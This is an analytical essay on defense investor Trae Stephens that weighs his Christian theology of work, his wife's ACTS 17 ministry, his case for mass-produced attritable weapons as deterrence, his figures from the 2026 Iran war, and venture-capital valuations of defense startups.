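Stephens's religious view of work is tied to his beliefs about the end of the world. He grew up in a conservative Southern Baptist church, where his grandfather was the pastor, and learned to expect an apocalypse that would destroy everything. He told Faith Driven Entrepreneur that this belief traps people in stagnation, because it implies that nothing they build will last. He now thinks God made humans in his image as creators, which makes them "co-creators with God". What they make today may become "building blocks for a New Jerusalem", the holy city at the end of the Bible. He gives the example of the printing press, which spread scripture.

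The theologian Miroslav Volf drew much the same contrast in the early 1990s, arguing that human work can have lasting value if God will transform the world rather than annihilate it. Volf was on the reading list of the faith-and-work group that Stephens and his wife, Michelle, started at their San Francisco church, according to Christianity Today's *Wouldn’t It Be Funny if We Tricked a Bunch of People* (2025).

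Printing presses fit this theology better than missiles do. Isaiah foresaw nations beating their swords into plowshares, so weapons can hardly be building blocks of the holy city. Stephens seems to see the difficulty, since he told Faith Driven Entrepreneur that defense work seems "kind of at odds" with God's plan. He then justified it indirectly, arguing that a strong deterrent prevents wars and that peace lets other people create abundance. On this argument, weapons are a necessity in a sinful world, which is an older and more defensible Christian position than treating them as co-creation. Luther argued in 1526 that a soldier could serve God in his profession.

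René Girard, the thinker Stephens discussed most in that interview, held that people copy one another's desires, end up wanting the same things and fall into conflict. Stephens added that imitating Jesus breaks the cycle. But Girard's theory makes building weapons harder to defend, because an arms race is a clear case of rivals copying each other. In his last major book, Girard argued that this kind of imitation drives war toward extremes. Stephens would have to explain why building a better arsenal calms the rivalry.

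His religious view of work also seems at odds with the essay. In Bring It Out's *Finding a Life-Giving Vocation with Trae Stephens* (January 2022), he told his pastor, Ben Pilgreen, that a job is a vocation that God gives. He said that society needs people in hospitality and fitness as much as in space flight and national security, and that nobody should judge one person's work better than another's. Ten months later, he and Wagner ranked people's work in the essay and called some of it unethical. Perhaps he meant the ranking only for a gifted few. But if all callings are equal, it is hard to see why a physicist with a tiki bar has done anything wrong.

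The topics listed for Stephens's May 2024 interview on the New Founding Podcast, *Good Mafias Come From the Crucible*, include "Theology of building", startups on "lame quests" and nuclear deterrence. He has also spoken to technologists about leadership, calling and AI at ACTS 17 Collective events, according to Religion News Service's *Silicon Valley’s Christ-curious moment*. In their 2025 interview, Shawn Ryan paraphrased Stephens as saying that Jesus would approve of AI weapons. That paraphrase goes well beyond the indirect argument Stephens made in his own words.

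### ACTS 17 and ministry to the powerful

Michelle Stephens is co-founder and executive director of the ACTS 17 Collective, a nonprofit that introduces successful people in technology and culture to Christianity. Its name is short for Acknowledging Christ in Technology and Society, and also refers to Acts 17, the Bible chapter in which Paul preaches in Athens. The idea came from Trae Stephens's 40th birthday party in 2023, where Peter Thiel spoke about forgiveness and miracles to more than 220 guests. Thiel spoke again at the group's first public event, in May 2024. Michelle Stephens told Christianity Today that about 45 percent of the people there weren't Christians.

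Stephens has an audience beyond his wife's group. Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* (2026) names him as a guest of the Hamilton Society, a discussion series that members of a Catholic parish started. The series has grown from 40 attendees to more than 600, but San Francisco's Christian population is about the same size as it was a decade ago.

Christianity Today's interviewer asked Michelle Stephens how parties with influential speakers fit Jesus's command to serve "the least of these". She answered that work for the poor, which she had done as a nurse in Honduras and South Africa, is no less important. She said the rich may need God even more because of the pressure of being treated as gods. She was less sure about the charge that people will profess faith to get close to Thiel. "I literally don't know," she said, adding that it keeps her up at night.

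Elizabeth Bruenig objected in The Atlantic that Christianity can't reliably "deliver socially desirable outcomes" and isn't meant to. Its martyrs followed it because they thought it was true. She was criticizing Silicon Valley's new interest in religion, but her point also counts against using Christianity to endorse good quests, which Stephens and Wagner define by their outcomes.

Two critics mention weapons directly. Anne Foerst, a theologian and computer scientist, said some evangelicals think that once they accept Jesus they no longer have to worry about things like "drone building". Her remark comes from a New York Times report that TaxProf Blog's *Seeking God, Or Peter Thiel, In Silicon Valley* reproduces at length. It doesn't describe Stephens well, since he has spent years defending his work on moral grounds. The American Spectator's *Christianity, Inc* describes him better. It complains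 that talk of "good quests" turns investors into "anointed knights on a sacred mission" and makes their decisions, including AI defense projects, look righteous from the start. That criticism fairly describes how the essay introduces Anduril.

In September 2025 ACTS 17 hosted four lectures by Thiel on the Antichrist, in which he suggested that government regulation of technology could lead to a single world state. Kevin Deal, an Episcopal priest in the city, told Religion News Service that the group so far seemed centered on Thiel's "apocalyptic cynicism". Michelle Stephens replied that critics don't see the prayer that goes into the events, but that doesn't answer Deal's complaint, which was about what Thiel said. She did disagree with Thiel when he called the group's work more important than all other Christian work in the world combined. "No one's work for the Lord is more important than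 another," she said. Her husband had told their pastor much the same in 2022.

Christians have ministered to the powerful for many centuries, and have sometimes had to refuse them something. In 390, the emperor Theodosius's soldiers massacred thousands of people at Thessalonica. Ambrose of Milan, the bishop who had baptized Augustine, then refused Theodosius communion until he did public penance. Ministers to weapons makers who followed that tradition would sometimes have to tell them not to build something. Michelle Stephens recommends gentler next steps to her guests: going to church, reading scripture and starting to give money away.

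## Deterrence, mass production and the Founders Fund case for defense companies

An engineer choosing between missiles and insulin pumps needs to know whether the missiles make war less likely. Stephens gives his fullest answer in *No Solvency, No Security*, an essay in the Winter 2025 issue of American Affairs. He wants weapons to deter war by convincing a rival that an attack would fail or bring losses that outweigh the gains. If a country would run out of missiles in the second week, a rival can plan to outlast it, so deterrence depends on how fast the country can replace what it fires. American weapons are mostly slow and expensive to replace. Stephens therefore wants the United States to buy attritable weapons, meaning ones cheap enough to lose, and to build factories that can produce them by the thousand. Private companies will build those factories only if they expect a profit, so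 his case for deterrence is also a case for investing in companies like Anduril.

Stephens shortened this for Sourcery to "the factory is the weapon". In the essay, he imagines Xi Jinping and his generals deciding not to start a war after calculating that American factories would deny them an advantage in munitions and that the war would be long, with unacceptable losses.

Most current weapons are hard to mass-produce because nobody designed them for it. Stephens writes that Anduril buys nearly 90 percent of its parts from commercial suppliers, powers its Fury aircraft with an engine common in business jets, and makes its Barracuda missile with the same processes used for bathtubs. He also relies on Wright's Law, named after an aircraft engineer who observed in 1936 that each doubling of output cuts the labor in an airframe by a roughly constant percentage. If each doubling cuts a missile's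 cost by 20 percent, the 8,000th missile, three doublings after the 1,000th, costs about half as much (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

Others have made the strategic part of Stephens's argument. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) had already argued that the state of American industry would "make or break" the country's defense strategy. *Over 5000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours of the Iran War* (2026), from FPRI, a foreign policy institute in Philadelphia, calls industrial capacity the foundation of deterrence.

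Stephens's argument is weaker when it moves from the need for factories to the case for private profit. His model is the mile-long plant at Willow Run, Michigan, where Ford built B-24 bombers in the Second World War. The federal government paid for that plant and owned it. A government that needs weapons factories can build them itself and hire companies to run them. Stephens could argue that private owners build faster and waste less, but he would need to show it.

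### Restraint and the arms race

In his just war argument, Stephens praised humanity for moving away from ever more lethal weapons. When he writes about deterrence, he wants China's leaders to expect unbearable losses, and he admires the "overwhelming superiority" in equipment that Eisenhower had in Normandy.

These two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. A country can deter an attack by threatening punishment, such as destroying the attacker's cities, or by making sure the attack would fail, which strategists call denial. Destroying cities would violate discrimination, and many Christian writers hold that even threatening it is wrong. Stephens's Taiwan scenario, though, is mostly about denial. Missiles that sink an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait kill combatants, and owning thousands of them doesn't make any single strike less discriminate.

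A government can use missiles meant for deterrence to fight a war elsewhere. The United States now has to replace the Tomahawk cruise missiles it used in what Navy Times' *Is the US running out of Tomahawk missiles* (2026) calls "the joint U.S.-Israeli war on Iran". *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, found that the country had enough munitions for that war, but that using them had opened a "window of vulnerability" in the western Pacific. So the United States weakened its deterrence of China partly by choosing to fight somewhere else. A larger stock would have reduced the damage, but it might also have made the choice to fight easier. Stephens drew lessons about production from the Iran war when he spoke to Arena, but he didn't discuss whether the war was just.

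A rival can also respond by arming. Stephens himself cites estimates that China has 232 times the American capacity to build ships, and that it could make a billion armed drones a year while the United States could make 100,000. If those estimates are roughly right, the United States can't win a race in volume, even with Anduril's factory in Ohio.

The best reply is that a defender doesn't have to match the attacker's output. China would have to carry an army across about a hundred miles of water, and ships cost far more and take far longer to build than the missiles that sink them. China also armed for decades while American production shrank, so American restraint probably wouldn't have stopped the buildup.

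I find the timing harder to answer.

Stephens cites a consensus in Washington that China is preparing for an attack on Taiwan by 2027, but Arsenal-1 won't reach full size until about 2031. A rival that watches the factory go up may decide to attack before Anduril finishes it. Japan's leaders reasoned similarly in 1941. They knew that American industry could far outproduce theirs and that the United States had begun a huge naval expansion the year before, and both facts pushed them toward striking early. The wartime production that Stephens admires won the war, but the prospect of it didn't prevent the attack. He could answer that most of that capacity was still potential in 1941, and that full stocks and running assembly lines deter better. That is probably true, but it means the risk of attack is greatest while the factory is being built.

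### His figures from the Iran war

The American campaign against Iran in early 2026 lasted 39 days before a ceasefire. CSIS's *Last Rounds* estimates that the United States may have used more than half its prewar stock of four key munitions. Stephens gave Arena several figures, most of which are accurate.

Stephens compared a $3 million Patriot interceptor with the $60,000 Iranian Shahed drone it might shoot down, a ratio of 50 to 1. *Lockheed Martin announces cheaper Patriot interceptor missile* (Sampson, 2026) gives about $4 million for the interceptor and $35,000 for the drone, or about 114 to 1. Stephens also said the United States had fired more than half of its Patriots. He is probably right, since according to CSIS figures in Small Wars Journal, the country had 2,330 of the newest type before the war and fired between 1,060 and 1,430 of them, or 45 to 61 percent.

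His production figure of about 685 Patriots a year is close to the 620 that Lockheed Martin delivered in 2025, but it will soon be out of date. *Lockheed Martin to triple PAC-3 MSE missile output* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the company plans to triple its capacity by 2030, which would be roughly 2,000 a year.

Stephens said American forces shot about 1,000 Tomahawks in "the first few weeks". Navy Times reported at least 850 after just over a month, and Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore* gives a CSIS estimate of more than 1,000 for the campaign, so his timeframe was a little short. His production figure of a few hundred a year was generous, since the Pentagon bought an average of only 86 a year over the past decade. At that rate, 1,000 missiles is nearly twelve years of purchases. Part of the shortage therefore comes from how few the Pentagon ordered,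 which a new manufacturer can't fix.

Stephens forecast that Anduril would produce 7,000 Barracuda-500 cruise missiles in 2027, ten times the output of Patriots or Tomahawks. The closest public figure for comparison is in Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026), which mentions Pentagon agreements announced in May to acquire 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles. Anduril would have to make the equivalent of 70 percent of that total in one year, or about 19 missiles a day, and Stephens expected Barracuda production in Ohio to start only in the fall of 2026. By comparison, Ford took about three years after breaking ground at Willow Run to reach a rate of one bomber an hour.

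The comparison also mixes different weapons. A Barracuda can't shoot down a drone or a ballistic missile, so it can't replace a Patriot. It can do some of a Tomahawk's work, but its warhead weighs about 100 pounds and the Tomahawk's weighs 1,000, so 7,000 Barracudas equal about 700 Tomahawks by total warhead weight. The smaller warhead may be enough for radars and trucks, where its smaller blast also endangers fewer bystanders, but it is too small to destroy a deep bunker.

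### Why cost per shot misleads

Ratios like 114 to 1, which make air defense sound absurd, leave out the value of the drone's target. Suppose a $35,000 drone has a one in five chance of destroying a $300 million radar. Letting it through costs $60 million on average, fifteen times the price of a $4 million interceptor. If the same drone is heading for a $1 million warehouse, letting it through costs $200,000 on average, and the interceptor is a waste. The drone's price doesn't affect either decision, but it matters over a whole campaign because it determines how many more drones the enemy can afford.

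Park found in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that American and allied defenses intercepted most attacks. Some got through and caused casualties and extensive damage to bases, but they didn't diminish military operations. The cost ratio doesn't include the large benefit of this protection.

But the ratio also leaves out scarcity, which strengthens Stephens's case. Park estimates that fewer than 1,000 Patriots remain, along with about 250 interceptors for THAAD, which stops ballistic missiles at higher altitudes. He sees no good alternative to these two against ballistic missiles. A Patriot fired at a drone can't be used later against a ballistic missile, which could do far more than $4 million in damage. Stephens adds that when the United States refills its own stocks first, Gulf states go to the bottom of the waiting list and may turn to China for weapons.

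His remedy is layered defense, with jamming and cheap interceptors for simple drones and Patriots kept for the most capable threats. This is sensible, but Anduril isn't the only company that can supply the cheap layers. In July Lockheed announced a Patriot interceptor for less than half the current price, as Sampson reported. The need for cheap layers also doesn't mean the military should buy as many cheap weapons as it can. Small Wars Journal warns that "more is not a strategy" when budgets are finite and production takes four years, and advises against rushing into a drone-heavy force.

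### The investment thesis

Stephens helped start Anduril after three years of looking for a defense company that Founders Fund could back. He criticized the defense market on a September 2024 panel, published as Statecraft's *How to Rebuild the Arsenal of Democracy*. He said the Pentagon wants new technology but doesn't want to pick winners among startups, so it splits its innovation money into "thousands of tiny little pots" that almost never lead to production. The big contracts go to five prime contractors that he thinks of as subsidiaries of the government. They grow by a few percent a year and earn margins of 7 to 12 percent on cost-plus contracts, under which the government covers their costs and adds a fee. A company paid this way has little reason to make a weapon cheaper, while one that develops a product with its own money and sells it at a set price keeps whatever it saves.

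Palantir spent years learning how hard it is to sell the military a finished product. In 2016 it sued the Army for planning to develop a data system without properly considering commercial ones, and won. Stephens told Sourcery that because of this experience, Anduril started "where Palantir was in year ten". He told the Statecraft panel that Anduril organized itself around winning major weapons programs instead of collecting small research contracts. In April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics over Lockheed, Boeing and Northrop Grumman for its program to build uncrewed fighters. Anduril's aircraft is called Fury.

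The other half of the thesis is about concentration. Stephens says Founders Fund has invested in thousands of companies over twenty years, and twelve of them produced over 95 percent of its returns. He thinks each industry tends to have one big winner, so space investors who missed SpaceX probably lost money. Of defense, he asked, "What if it was just Anduril?" A fund that believes this should put a lot of money into a few companies and avoid their imitators.

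His later investments mostly avoid competing with Anduril. Arena mentions Varda Space Industries, which makes drugs in orbit and has return capsules useful for hypersonic testing, and Nominal, which makes software for testing hardware. He discussed other Founders Fund companies, including General Matter, which plans to enrich uranium, with Sourcery. These companies could make the country stronger without building weapons, which fits his view that industry and defense depend on each other.

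### Startups at 100 times revenue

In June 2026 Stephens told Lazarus that virtually every mid-stage defense startup was priced at 50, 100 or 200 times its revenue, while the underlying industry was valued at 2 to 2.5 times. He called this "completely disconnected from reality". Investors were behaving as if there would be twenty Andurils, he said, but he expected only "a couple of new credible players" and dismissed the rest as noise. He expected most of the others to fail because their founders were too proud to sell for less than their last valuation.

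A startup with $20 million in revenue, valued at 100 times revenue, is worth $2 billion. If investors eventually value it like the rest of the industry, at 2.5 times revenue, it will need $800 million in revenue to still be worth $2 billion. That is 40 times its current revenue, so it would have to grow about 45 percent a year for ten years, and its investors would have earned nothing. To earn them 15 percent a year over that decade, it would have to grow about 66 percent a year and reach $3.2 billion in revenue. A few companies manage this, but a whole industry can't when most of its sales go to one government.

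Anduril was valued at $61 billion in May 2026, about 28 times its 2025 revenue of $2.2 billion. By the same test, it needs about $24 billion in revenue to justify that valuation. That is eleven times its 2025 revenue and would take growth of 27 percent a year for a decade. For investors to earn 15 percent a year, revenue would have to grow 46 percent a year. This is possible, since Anduril more than doubled its revenue in 2025, but few companies keep up such growth for ten years. The $90 billion valuation in October was about 41 times 2025 revenue, though the multiple on 2026 revenue is presumably lower. Lockheed was worth $130 billion in July, according to Jeans and Wang, on annual sales of about $75 billion.

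The result depends heavily on the final multiple. If investors still paid 10 times revenue for Anduril in 2036, it would need only $6.1 billion in revenue to hold its May value. Stephens told Sourcery that software is the core of everything Anduril does. That supports a high multiple, because software costs little to copy. But he told Arena that Anduril was changing from a tech startup into "a defense production company", and investors pay much lower multiples for production companies.

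Stephens would ideally like Anduril to go public in the next couple of years, according to Fortune (2026), but Schimpf, a fellow founder and the chief executive, sees no rush. He called this "a hype-y time" and said companies that go public in the middle of a hype cycle give their shareholders a bad three-year return.

### Does venture capital distort defense policy?

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues that venture capital brings its need for rapid growth into military affairs, where it encourages urgency, inflated promises and pressure to loosen the rules. The arithmetic above shows why this could happen. Twenty companies with $24 billion each in annual revenue would take in $480 billion, while the Pentagon spent roughly $300 billion on developing and buying weapons in 2025. Investors who have paid for that growth need the government to spend more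 or to buy from their companies instead of the primes, and in either case they gain when politicians believe that war is close.

The Hoover Institution's *Venture Capital and National Security*, published in November 2026, replies that venture-backed startups are a privately financed reserve for the military, with investors carrying much of the early cost and risk. Investors pay for a failed startup, whereas taxpayers have already paid for a cost-plus program by the time it fails. The primes also lobby for their programs, so the pressure from lobbying would continue without venture capital.

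This protects taxpayers only while the government can let a company fail. Stephens suspects that the Air Force gave Boeing the contract for its next fighter, the F-47, partly to keep the company's defense business alive, and he compared the award to the bank bailouts of 2008. If the military comes to depend on Anduril for thousands of missiles a year, the government will have the same reason to rescue Anduril.

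Stephens gains from nearly every conclusion he defends. When Trump's side contacted him about military reform in November 2024, Fortune put Anduril's value at $14 billion, and it is now more than six times that. According to Park, the administration has asked Congress for $95 billion for munitions in 2027. Even Stephens's warning about other startups helps Anduril, since it is a reason to direct contracts and capital to the leader, and if rivals' prices fell, Anduril could buy them for less.

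Stephens may still be right. He was warning of a defense bubble in 2024, which can't have pleased every founder his own firm has backed. People with no financial stake in Anduril agree that munitions stocks are low and slow to replace, including those at POGO, a watchdog group that often criticizes Pentagon spending. POGO's *The American Military's Center of Gravity* asks Congress to check how fast each munition gets used up, what it costs compared with its target and how long it takes to replace. The same checks would be useful for Anduril's Barracuda.
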